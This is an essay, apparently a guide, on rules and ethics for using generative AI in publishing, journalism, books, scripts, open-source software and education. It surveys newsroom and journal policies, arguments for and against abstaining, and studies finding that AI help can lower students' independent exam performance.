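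The paper justifies its ban on AI editing by saying that several human editors already go over each article, but that shows only that it can manage without AI. A better reason might be that student editors are there partly to learn to edit. Quanta Magazine, which covers science and mathematics, also doesn't publish stories drafted or edited with AI, because of concerns about accuracy, its credibility and its relationship with readers.

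By contrast, the Washington Times's policy of January 2026 lets AI draft some stories. A team called the AI News Desk chooses which ones, and its members check, edit and approve each story before the newspaper publishes it with a label. The newspaper expects this to bring wider coverage and faster breaking news. It still forbids invented quotes and deceptive images. Individual reporters must agree the terms with a manager before they use AI.

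The news company Axios has become more permissive about AI. In July 2025, Semafor's *Fortune and Axios warm to AI* reported that Axios was relaxing its rule against AI-written stories. By March 2026, its chief operating officer was telling OpenAI, whose software Axios uses, that AI had a part in everything from creating stories to distributing them. Reporters could put a draft into a custom chatbot, the Axiomizer, to get sharper headlines and clearer explanations of why a story matters. Axios (2026) still said in April that everything it published needed "a human touch", which could mean almost any amount of human editing.

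An employer can expect staff to learn about AI as well as limit how they use it. Two days later, Axios (2026) told staff in a memo that it expected everyone to "enthusiastically learn about AI", though it accepted that AI tools might never be the bulk of a reporter's job. In *Writing with AI*, Axios's chief executive, VandeHei, describes having AI challenge his ideas, imitate his style and edit his columns. He often finds its editing better than that of his favourite human editor. He also warns that people who lazily let AI think for them are "playing with fire". If his experience is typical, newsrooms that ban AI editing are giving up something useful, and they will give up more as the software improves.

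In July 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review reported that most newsrooms with AI policies banned AI for writing and for creating images, which puts them closer to The Stanford Daily than to The Washington Times on drafting. But policies can differ within one city. Poynter (2026) found that Axios reporters in Indianapolis used ChatGPT to analyse data and sort documents, while two local television stations followed their owner's rule that all writing and reporting must be the work of the people involved.

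Outside contributors can easily misjudge what a newspaper will accept. The financier Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI for an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, and said he now used it for everything he wrote. The Journal defended the article. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked 24 American newspapers about their rules, and none of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written opinion article (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). Editors who didn't reply may be more lenient, but a contributor can't safely assume that.

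The table compares five of these policies. For newspapers, "reviewing" means editing a colleague's article.

| Use | ICMJE | Springer Nature | Wellcome | The Stanford Daily | The Washington Times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language correction | Generally acceptable; disclose | Allowed; declare | Allowed; no need to declare | Banned | Allowed if an editor approves the changes |
| Drafting | Depends on the context; disclose | Help allowed, but not with a whole manuscript; declare | Help allowed, but no section without human involvement; declare | Banned | Allowed with a label and an editor's approval |
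| Analysis | Check and disclose | Allowed with human checks; declare | Allowed; declare | Data work allowed with human checks | Allowed with human checks |
| Images | Disclose | Mostly banned | No faked or manipulated research images | Banned | Allowed if disclosed and not deceptive |
| Reviewing | Follow the journal's policy or ask | Secure tools may help but not judge | Side tasks only | Banned | AI may suggest edits; an editor decides |

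All five allow AI in analysis, and they disagree most about drafting. One rejects even language correction, which many people regard as harmless.

### Books and scripts

For rules on AI, book authors depend mainly on their contracts, and many want publishers to accept limits too. In 2025 a group of authors asked publishers in an open letter to keep AI out of the writing, copy editing, design and audiobook narration of books. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between a spell-checker and a machine that does the first copy edit, and notes that some news sites already offer AI narration. These are good objections to a rule meant to keep readers from being deceived, but they matter less if the aim is to protect the livelihoods of editors, designers and narrators, who lose work to AI even when the publisher is open about using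 it.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors can use it if a human wrote the text, though the guild allows minor AI help such as grammar correction. Like bloggers' earlier website badges, the mark relies largely on authors' honesty. But authors must sign an agreement to use it, so a false claim could be a breach of contract.

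Copyright gives authors a more practical reason to limit AI drafting. American law protects only human authorship, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a work with a machine as its sole author can't be registered. Book contracts commonly require authors to promise that the work is original and that they own the rights. An author who submits several AI-written chapters may have no copyright in them to sell.

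After a long strike, screenwriters won protection for their pay and credit in the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios. Under it, AI didn't count as a writer, and text it produced didn't count as source material. A studio therefore couldn't generate a rough script and then pay a human the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers could use AI if the company agreed, but the company couldn't require it. The company also had to tell writers if any material it gave them came from AI. These terms ran until May 2026, so a screenwriter should check the contract now in force.

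The guild uses its authorship rule to make sure studios pay and credit writers, whereas the medical editors want someone to answer for the work. A studio could fully meet the editors' concern by having a human take responsibility for an AI-written script, but the writers would still be out of work.

### Open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and often accept changes from strangers. In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with generative AI. Its governing council was concerned about copyright because a model might reproduce code that the project had no right to use. It also feared that volunteers would spend too much time reviewing code that looked plausible but didn't work, and it had ethical objections to the AI industry.

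The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accept AI-assisted code if a named person takes responsibility for it. Each change carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit it. AI tools mustn't add that line. The contributor must review the code, make sure it complies with the project's licence and sign in their own name. A separate line records which AI tool helped.

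Gentoo's concern about quality is a weaker reason for its ban than it was in 2024, because AI now writes much better code. The ban is also hard to enforce against contributors who carefully hide their AI use, so it mostly restrains honest ones. But the signature the kernel requires doesn't make up for the time a volunteer spends on a bad submission. The kernel's rule works best where reviewers know the contributors or can start ignoring those who waste their time. A programmer who contributes to both projects needs to know which rule applies before using an AI coding tool, because Gentoo wouldn't accept AI-generated code even if the programmer understood every line.

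### Why the rules keep changing

Some publishers have relaxed their rules as AI tools have become part of ordinary work. The Guardian used to bar AI text and images from publication except in special circumstances. According to State of Digital Publishing, since March 2026 it has allowed limited uses with a senior editor's permission, such as transcribing audio, describing images for blind readers and analysing parliamentary documents. *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* reports that all staff must now also take AI training.

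Others have become stricter or extended their rules to more people. In September 2026, the staff of The Austin Chronicle, a Texas weekly, adopted an *AI policy* (2026) that new staff, contributors and interns must also agree to. The paper also changed its submission forms to discourage readers from using generative AI in letters to the editor.

Funders have had to deal with the volume of applications as well as their quality. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, began introducing eight changes to its assessment process in October 2026, citing both generative AI and growing demand. A new policy from the Australian Research Council (ARC) took effect in April 2026. It still lets applicants use AI as a support tool but holds them responsible for the intellectual content.

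Some of these changes loosen the rules and others tighten them, so an author can't assume that an old rule has been relaxed. It's worth rereading the policy for each submission and saving a dated copy.

### When two sets of rules apply

People who write for more than one field can get into trouble over something their own field considers trivial. Tofel describes a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School who used AI to condense his own work for an article in the Financial Times. This broke the newspaper's rules, and the newspaper added a note to the article. Tofel questions whether such a rule makes sense when the professor had written the original himself. Wellcome, by contrast, counts shortening an application as minimal use, which applicants don't have to declare.

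It's usually better to follow the rules of the publication you're writing for, since its editors decide whether to accept the work and its readers expect those rules to apply. Following the strictest rule everywhere would be safe, but it would sometimes rule out useful help. For example, a researcher who writes in a second language would have to give up grammar help that ICMJE considers useful for such authors, just because a newspaper she writes for once a year forbids it.

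The stricter rule makes sense for text that may appear in both places. Suppose a biologist has AI polish the abstract of a paper, discloses this to the journal and later copies three of its sentences into an article for Quanta. The abstract followed the journal's rules, but Quanta doesn't allow sentences edited with AI. The biologist could avoid this by keeping the unpolished version to copy from, or by not using AI on any passage they expect to reuse.

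Confidential material needs the stricter rule too, because the duty to protect it doesn't depend on where the writer publishes. A journalist who also reviews grant applications for Wellcome can't put one into a newsroom's chatbot, even if the newsroom lets staff use it freely. Writers also have to follow an outside publication's rules when their own employer encourages AI use. An Axios reporter who offers an opinion article to a newspaper that bans AI drafting has to follow the ban.

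If a policy is unclear or doesn't cover the intended use, the writer can describe that use to the editor before starting and keep the reply. An editor can answer "May I use AI to shorten my own draft?" in one line, and asking it would have avoided the note in the Harvard professor's case.

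## Decide whether to use generative AI at all

Professional codes and publishers' policies often limit the use of generative AI but seldom require it, so people can usually choose not to use it. Eugene Wallingford, an educator who also programs, avoids it almost entirely. He has never used AI to produce text or code in place of his own, even in an email. He made one exception to avoiding AI, for a research project in which he and a student trained a model on the public writings of a well-known educator from the past, then asked it about present-day education.

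People who abstain from generative AI usually reason from a factual claim to the conclusion that they shouldn't use it. The claim may be false, or the conclusion may not follow from it. For example, some data centres pollute the air, but it doesn't follow that asking a chatbot for a recipe adds noticeably to the pollution. *Against Vibes Part 2* (Bowman, 2026) checks the common arguments for both problems. Bowman, who runs a research lab at the University of British Columbia, dislikes the AI industry and believes people must avoid causing harm whenever they can, however much good the harmful act might also do. Even so, only the argument about the industry's power persuades him, and he doesn't think it requires people to abstain.

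### Wanting to do the work yourself

Wallingford's main reason is much like Sivers's: he loves to write and program and already has too little time for either. This reason doesn't depend on AI having faults, and it needs little moral argument, since people may spend their time on what they enjoy. But it applies only to work a person likes doing, so a love of programming doesn't give someone a reason to write their own insurance claims. Wallingford also says that if he ever needed an assistant, he would look for a student, who might benefit from the work.

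Wu (2025), in *where AI cannot follow*, passes on similar advice from a creative director at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who suggests finding a "sacred space" where AI isn't allowed. His own is making music.

A programmer who works in academia gives a related reason in *Why I don't use generative AI*. When he reads code, he tries to work out what its author was thinking, and he believes that code produced by a model has no thinking behind it. He also suspects that relying on AI would rot his brain, though he hasn't seen this happen to his colleagues.

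### Energy and water

An ordinary chat request usually uses little energy. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, adjusted 134 published estimates to count the same equipment and estimated that a short chat answer uses 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt bulb for two minutes. Google has also measured energy use on its own working systems. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Gemini in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, less than a television uses in nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

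Google's figure leaves out training, outside networks and the user's own device. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* includes a share of the energy spent developing the model and estimates about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. Twenty such messages would add 12 Wh, or 0.04%, to the roughly 29,000 Wh an average American household uses in a day.

Other uses need far more. The table gives Bahi's figures, which leave out training. A reasoning answer is one the model works out at length before replying, and an agent is an AI program that carries out a task by itself in many steps.

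| Use | Energy (Wh) | Range of estimates (Wh) | Would run a 10-watt bulb for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 2 minutes |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 7 minutes |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 28 minutes |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 12 hours |
| One task given to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 15 hours |

The agent figure comes from one heavy user, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, covers eight weeks of his own work. He typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which called the model more than 14,000 times and used roughly 170 kilowatt-hours. The true figure could be from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours, because Anthropic doesn't publish what its models consume. A year at that rate would emit about 370 kg of carbon dioxide, half as much as a return flight between San Francisco and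 New York.

Chat accounts for a small part of AI's electricity use. The Decoder criticised Google's television comparison as public relations, arguing that the real impact comes from billions of prompts a day. By Bahi's arithmetic, though, a billion short answers a day would draw a steady 14 megawatts, while AI as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, at least a thousand times as much. Agents could change this, because if a billion people each gave them ten tasks a day, the agents would use nearly as much electricity as analysts expect all the world's data centres to use in 2026.

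Water use is similar. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Andy Masley's estimate that American AI data centres used as much water in 2023 as 25,000 Americans, and might use ten times that by 2030. But a national total can hide a shortage in one dry county, and local harm does happen. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near a data centre after xAI installed gas turbines there.

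The moral argument from energy use is also weak. Bowman points out that using electricity isn't harmful in itself and that the harm depends on how it's generated. Hausfather calculates that mostly clean power would cut his AI emissions by about 90%. He rejects "guilt or abstinence" and sends simple jobs to smaller models, which need perhaps a fifth to a seventh of the energy for the same amount of text. Energy use is a poor reason to give up AI if you only chat with it, especially if you drive or fly. It's a better reason to use agents and video generators sparingly.

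### Training on other people's work

AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of writing, art and code, mostly without asking the people who made it. Wu, an artist and programmer, calls this "stolen labor" and refuses to put it in her finished work, so she won't publish AI images or have ChatGPT write her blog posts. She does have it suggest titles and write alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people. She publishes those too, so her limit isn't quite as firm as it sounds, but she describes it as a balance that keeps her reliance on other people's work small.

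A software engineer disagrees in the newsletter *I Will No Doubt Get Lots Of Productive Work Done* (2026), arguing that the companies should have asked and paid, but that this is between them and the authors and has no bearing on whether to use the result. The argument would be more convincing if the companies weren't still training new models, partly with their customers' money.

Bowman dismisses the complaint because he doubts that training has cost publishers much, and because he thinks copyright itself does harm by giving one party a monopoly until 70 years after the author's death. But consent is a separate issue from copyright, so an illustrator could agree with him about copyright and still object to a company using her drawings, without her permission, to build software that competes with her.

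People can test whether consent is their real reason for avoiding AI by imagining a model whose makers had asked and paid everyone whose work it was trained on. Heiss, who calls AI "always ethically fraught", is enthusiastic about Indigenous communities in New Zealand building their own model to help preserve Māori dialects. The abstaining programmer has thought about models built with consent and still doesn't want one, so consent can't be his deciding reason.

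### Jobs

Bowman suspects that many executives blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway. He also doubts that models can do skilled people's jobs, though that doubt is less plausible now than when he wrote in March 2026.

One person's use of AI usually doesn't destroy a job, even if AI as a whole destroys many. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a phone contract wouldn't otherwise have hired a lawyer. But a novelist who generates a book cover she would otherwise have commissioned costs an illustrator a fee. The engineer avoids image, video and audio generators partly because they harm artists more directly than other AI tools do.

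This argument therefore supports the narrow limit of not using AI for work you would otherwise pay someone to do. Even that is debatable, because people don't normally owe repeat business to those they used to hire, and the novelist might spend the money she saves on a better copy editor.

### The power of AI companies

Bowman accepts the argument that AI companies are gaining power over everyone else, above all workers, and using it to do harm. For example, they push AI into search engines, customer service and police work whether or not it improves them. He concludes that people have a duty to deny the industry power.

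But he doubts that people give the industry power just by using its products. He argues that most of its funding comes from investors and lenders, and that many subscriptions seem to lose money, so the companies would be just as powerful if everyone boycotted them. This can't be right, because investors are counting on future customers and would leave if there weren't any. Revenue also matters more than he allows. Ostrovsky reports that the fastest-growing AI company's revenue has been rising about tenfold a year.

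*Why I don't use generative AI* builds on Bowman's essay but reaches a stricter conclusion. It argues that even free use gives AI companies power, because they measure how much people use their models and present the numbers as proof of demand. Bowman later called this point "pretty compelling", though it counts against his own practice of mostly refusing to pay but using paid-tier models that he gets free through his university.

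### One user among a billion

One person's use of generative AI adds almost nothing to whatever harm it does. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. The engineer, who sometimes pays Anthropic $20 a month, considers that a tiny contribution to a company that has raised billions. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem with meat, cheap clothes and carbon emissions.

One reply is that small contributions occasionally have large effects. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagined a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so on average each purchase causes one more chicken to be ordered. Mark Budolfson (2019), in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism*, answered that real supply chains have so much waste and spare stock that a single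 purchase has far less effect than this average.

Budolfson's answer seems to fit AI, because companies plan data centres years ahead and wouldn't notice one closed account. Even if Kagan is right, each user is responsible only for an average share of the harm. For the energy used in chat, that share is about 0.6 Wh per message.

Christopher Kutz (2000) gives a different reply in *Complicity*, arguing that people are accountable for what they intentionally do together, whatever difference each of them makes. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, where no single aircrew's absence would have saved the city. Most chatbot users take no part in an AI company's plans, so they are less complicit than its staff or investors.

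The abstaining programmer also worries about being complicit through his influence on colleagues. If he used AI and disclosed it, he thinks they would take that as an endorsement, just as their enthusiasm has influenced him. This argument is stronger than the one about usage figures, because one person may have much more influence on a group of twenty colleagues than on the total for a billion users.

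Refusing can also be a matter of integrity. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams (1973) described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it. Williams objected to any theory that requires George to set aside his convictions as soon as the results favour taking the job. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI company is doing wrong can reasonably refuse to deal with it even if the refusal has no effect. But a colleague who doesn't share that conviction has no such reason to refuse. Integrity also matters to people who don't abstain, such as Heiss, who uses Claude for code and admits he feels bad about it.

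The last reply, about acting together, comes from Julia Nefsky (2017). In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, she argued that an act can help bring about an outcome that is still open and might fail for lack of such acts. How strong a reason this is to abstain depends on what the abstainer hopes to achieve. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, shares many of the abstainers' fears but argues that "we cannot boycott it out of existence". Getting one company to change one policy is a more realistic aim.

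### Boycotts and changing provider

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began in January 2026. According to The Financial News (2026), its organisers promised to continue until OpenAI's leaders stopped funding Donald Trump, the Republican Party and the technology industry's political groups. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that they also objected to the American immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants.

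The campaign grew from about 17,000 pledges to more than 700,000 declared participants by 19 February, and then to 2.5 million after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reports that the last figure combined website pledges with social media shares and app data, which makes it hard to interpret because someone can share a post without cancelling anything. Even if all 2.5 million took part, they were less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million users.

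The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295% after the Pentagon deal, though the percentage is hard to interpret without the usual daily number. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, found the campaign to delete ChatGPT still active in June. ChatGPT had more users by then than before, so the boycott may have slowed its growth but didn't stop it.

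According to Euronews (2026), QuitGPT recommended other chatbots, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and strongly advised against Grok. It never asked people to give up AI. Switching makes sense for someone who objects to a particular company's politics or to the turbines in Memphis, but it does little for someone who objects to training without consent, which is common across the industry.

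Other boycotts target all of generative AI. In July 2026, 150 French public figures called for one over copyright, the environment and creative jobs. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) questions whether a boycott could have much effect when businesses buy so much AI from other businesses, and whether law and regulation would work better. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) calls for a public boycott on safety grounds. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, thinks AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity but could cause catastrophes, and that the leading companies have no serious plan to prevent them. He would end the boycott if the companies reformed. That goal is clearer than abolishing AI but much vaguer than QuitGPT's, because boycotters would have to agree on when AI had become trustworthy enough.

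### What refusal gives up

The engineer weighs personal benefit against direct, localised harm. Programming agents easily pass this test because they do jobs that would otherwise not be worth the time. One adapted a tool during a lunch break, a job that would have taken the engineer two or three hours by hand. Image generators fail because they offer the engineer no benefit and hurt artists.

The rule is practical, but it is lenient towards harms to which millions of people each contribute a tiny amount, such as climate change. The engineer partly allows for this by counting the environmental harm anyway and promising to reconsider if evidence shows that it is much larger.

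Others have more to lose by refusing. A researcher writing in a second language may need AI to get a paper past reviewers who mistake clumsy English for poor thinking. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that even interviewees who were sceptical of AI-written posts welcomed AI translation and alt text because they let more people take part. One noted that some people can't type the long descriptions that good alt text requires. Another thought AI might give a voice to people who are afraid to post, but wondered whether that voice would really be their own.

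These are opinions about what would help, and the researchers didn't test them. They don't oblige people who need no such help to use AI, but they are a reason not to shame everyone who uses it, and not to abstain in ways that leave other people worse off. For example, a blogger who stops using AI for alt text should write the descriptions by hand so that blind readers still have them.

### How people judge particular cases

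Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed 20 people between June and August 2026 about when AI belongs on Mastodon and Bluesky, two social networks that spread control among many users and organisations. The sample included ordinary users, software developers, moderators and administrators from five countries. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, each person thought aloud about seven uses of AI:

- writing a post from bullet points
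- making an image to go with a post
- shortening a post
- correcting its grammar
- summarising a feed
- choosing what appears in a feed
- helping users describe what they want to see

People set different limits for the same case. One avoided AI images because of their effect on artists. Another doubted that a post needed an AI image but would accept one with a label. A third, concerned about energy, wanted both a label and a good reason for making the image. Images do use more energy than text, but at Bahi's figure of 1.2 Wh each, the amount is still very small.

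The same person could also judge similar uses differently. One person was happy for AI to shorten an announcement but not to shorten a post in which someone had "poured out [their] heart".

Several people changed their minds as they talked. One started with the view "AI bad!" and left thinking that some uses could help. Another disliked AI summaries because they might separate writers from their readers, but softened after thinking of using one to catch up on a trending topic. Others kept their position but could state it more precisely.

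The researchers recruited mainly through public announcements, so the 20 interviews can't show how common each of these views is. The imagined scenarios may also have made AI look better than it would in practice, since most offered a use with an obvious benefit and none described a polluted neighbourhood or an illustrator who had lost a commission. Someone deciding whether to abstain could do a fairer version of the exercise by listing the last ten things they did, or might have done, with AI, and noting what each one saved them and who, if anyone, it harmed.

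## Decide whether the task is for the result or for practice

Someone who hasn't ruled out generative AI still has to decide which tasks to give it. The most common advice is to use it for tasks done for the result, but not for tasks done for practice. People who give this advice usually explain it with an analogy to weightlifting.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang popularized the comparison with weight training in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, which The New Yorker published in August 2024. He cited the linguist Emily Bender's observation that teachers don't set essays because the world needs more of them. Students write essays to learn to think, so using ChatGPT for an assignment is, he wrote, "like bringing a forklift into the weight room". In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, a 2025 interview from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he compared students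 to athletes who don't yet know which sport they will play but will benefit from strength in any sport.

Chiang was talking about students. Miessler (2025), in *Keep the Robots Out of the Gym*, applied the idea to working adults and called the two kinds of task "Job" and "Gym". Someone whose job is to move heavy things should use a machine, because the aim is to get them moved. Miessler, who writes about technology, counts critical thinking, problem solving and building arguments among his own gym tasks. He admits he will hand many of them to AI anyway, because his paid work is largely made up of such tasks. To compensate, he has his AI assistant quiz him every week on how it did them and why.

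In *Should You Use AI for a Task?* (July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier takes up Miessler's version and adds the condition that the AI must be able to do the job reliably before anyone asks whether it should. He also extends "gym" to cover poems and uplifting political speeches, because there the process matters as much as the product. That is a different reason for avoiding AI, since a poet with nothing left to learn may still owe her readers her own words.

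### A memo, a report and a bug

Schneier's example is the policy memo he assigns his students, which is a practice task because nobody will act on it. His students try to quickly get past the discomfort of turning ideas into sentences, but he thinks that discomfort is how people test their ideas and find out what they believe. When a graduate writes the same kind of memo for a minister, the task is mostly for the result.

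A routine monthly report looks like an easy case for AI. Schneier puts instruction manuals, sales presentations and legal briefs in the same group because people "just need the words". A commenter on his essay replied that the words also need to be right, and complained about AI-written software instructions that refer to nonexistent menu items. Schneier's reliability condition covers this objection, but legal briefs are an odd example because many lawyers have filed fabricated citations.

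Chiang also expects organisations to demand more routine documents if AI can produce them with almost no effort. He imagines one person using AI to expand a bulleted list into a document and the recipient using AI to turn it back into a list. Before giving a report to AI, a writer could first ask whether the reader would accept the list instead.

Debugging, or finding and fixing faults in a program, is harder to classify. The employer wants the fault gone. But another commenter on Schneier's essay, Lambda, pointed out that a programmer who tracks down a fault by reading the code also learns how the code works and stays good at reading it. A programmer who asks AI for the fix gets neither benefit. That may not matter for a script they will run once, but it probably does for a system they will maintain for years.

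### When a task is both

Lambda's broader objection is that few tasks are done purely for the result or purely for practice, because people mostly develop their abilities as a side effect of getting things done. If so, the rule is unclear for most tasks. It could even do harm, because a worker who gives AI every task the employer wants only for the result may get very little practice.

As a partial answer, Miessler suggests that people first decide who they want to be and which skills that requires, then notice when AI is doing work that would exercise those skills. A programmer who wants to stay good at debugging could spend half an hour looking for each bug before asking AI for help, or fix one bug in five without it. It isn't clear how much practice it takes to maintain a skill, so any such quota is a guess.

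People can also let some skills go. An accountant who can no longer add long columns by hand has lost little, because calculators are always available and almost never wrong. Someone unsure about a task could ask whether they would mind being unable to do it alone in two years. They would probably mind most if they needed the skill to check the AI's work.

A third commenter wrote about students who want the diploma more than the learning, and suggested that they may be "choosing wisely". A teacher may set an essay as practice, while the student writes it for the grade. A student who doesn't use AI may also look worse if all their classmates do. The rule can't settle this, because it only helps people pursue the goals they already have.

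The best reply to a student who only wants the grade is that relying on AI may not get it. Students who let AI do their homework seem to do worse in supervised exams, so the strategy fails where those exams decide the grade. Where coursework decides it, the case for the rule is weaker. Its defenders can argue that a diploma loses its value if graduates can't do anything, but one student's restraint won't prevent that, so the course itself has to change.

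### How courses draw the line

The AI Assessment Scale, developed by Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues, lets teachers choose one of five levels of AI use for each assignment. At the lowest level, students use no AI. At the next three, they can use it for planning, then as a collaborator on the text, then for any part of the work. At the highest, they explore new uses of it. A teacher can ban AI from an essay meant to teach argument and allow it in a project where the finished product matters.

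The scale makes it clear to students what the teacher wants, but the middle levels are hard to enforce. A teacher who lets students use AI to plan an essay at home can't tell whether they also used it to write part of the essay.

The University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach drops partial bans on AI, which nobody can enforce. In the secure lane, staff supervise assessments such as exams and control whether students use AI. In the open lane, students may use it. This is fairer to honest students, who no longer compete with classmates who secretly break the rules. But students do much of their practice in the open lane, where they decide how much of the work to do themselves, so they need a personal limit more than students under a ban do.

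*Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a course that allowed AI on assignments and then gave students written quizzes based on them. Students who reported using more AI did no better or worse on the quizzes. This is only weakly encouraging because, judging from the paper's statistics, only about 14 students were involved.

*Argus* (2026) uses a much larger dataset and scores homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2026, those scores had a correlation of about −0.52 with midterm exam results. A class of 14 would usually be too small to establish even a correlation that strong. Across all semesters, students with the least suspicious homework averaged 73.6% in exams, against 42.5% for those with the most suspicious. *Argus* doesn't show how much of this gap AI caused, since students who were already struggling may have been more likely to use it.

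### Trials with students

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial ran four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input to guide students with hints, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

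GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss, which suggests that the kind of help matters. But the gain in practice grades from GPT Tutor also disappeared, so even a well-designed tutor can make students look much better than they are.

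A similar effect can appear within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the largest, everyone did three easy fraction problems alone and then eleven more, for which half of them had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.2 SD. In a smaller trial with reading questions, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%.

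The other fractions trial found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but this result is less trustworthy because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Weak participants with AI could reach that threshold by copying its answers, but those without it couldn't. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which made the control group look stronger. The researchers fixed this in the larger trial by testing everyone before the AI appeared.

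Liu and colleagues also measured persistence by counting how often people skipped a problem. The AI group skipped more in all three trials, but in the largest trial the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also lost no money by skipping, because their pay didn't depend on their answers, whereas a student in an exam has more reason to keep trying. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

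How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the largest trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so this doesn't prove that hints are safer. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, well above the control group, which hadn't used AI either. They must have differed from the control group in some other way, perhaps in motivation, and the people who asked for hints may have too.

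Access to AI doesn't always reduce learning, and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access improved it. A trial published in October 2026 found no clear effect either way. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs at Carnegie Mellon University. Students randomly chosen to get the course's AI tools early scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but about 2.5 points lower on the next exam, after adjusting for earlier results. The exam difference was small enough to be due to chance.

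This trial tested the course's own tools rather than AI against no AI. The course allowed other resources outside exams, so students still waiting for access may have been using ordinary ChatGPT. That could have hidden a harm or a benefit.

Once everyone had access, each extra 100 messages a student sent to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam. Using a separate tool that commented only on students' own attempts was not associated with lower scores. However, less confident students used the chatbot more, and the researchers could adjust only for the confidence and grades they had measured. Students who were falling behind for other reasons may have asked for more help.

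### Longer studies of schoolwork

The trials don't show what happens when students use AI every day for months. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county over 30 months. They compared how students' results changed after they started using AI with how results changed over the same period among students who never used it. This method, difference-in-differences, allows the two groups to start at different levels but assumes that, without AI, their results would have changed in the same way.

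After about six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Scores also fell in the entrance exams, which cover several years of material, but it took about two years for the losses to reach 24% in the high-school exam and 18% in the college exam. These losses are especially relevant to students who care only about grades, because in China the entrance exams decide which schools and universities they can attend.

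The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously fast. Users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did about as well as those students on exams, even though their higher homework scores suggested they were using AI. They hadn't been better students beforehand. A student might therefore try keeping homework time constant instead of giving up AI. But the researchers warn that forcing everyone to spend longer might not work, since the students who kept their hours may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI.

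These effects are very large. A 20% fall in the monthly average was 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to below about 92% of it. When measured one subject at a time, the fall was about half as many standard deviations. Students saved only 5–6% of their weekly study time on homework, which can't easily explain such a fall by itself. The researchers suggest that these students were probably outsourcing other schoolwork too, and learning less in class as a result.

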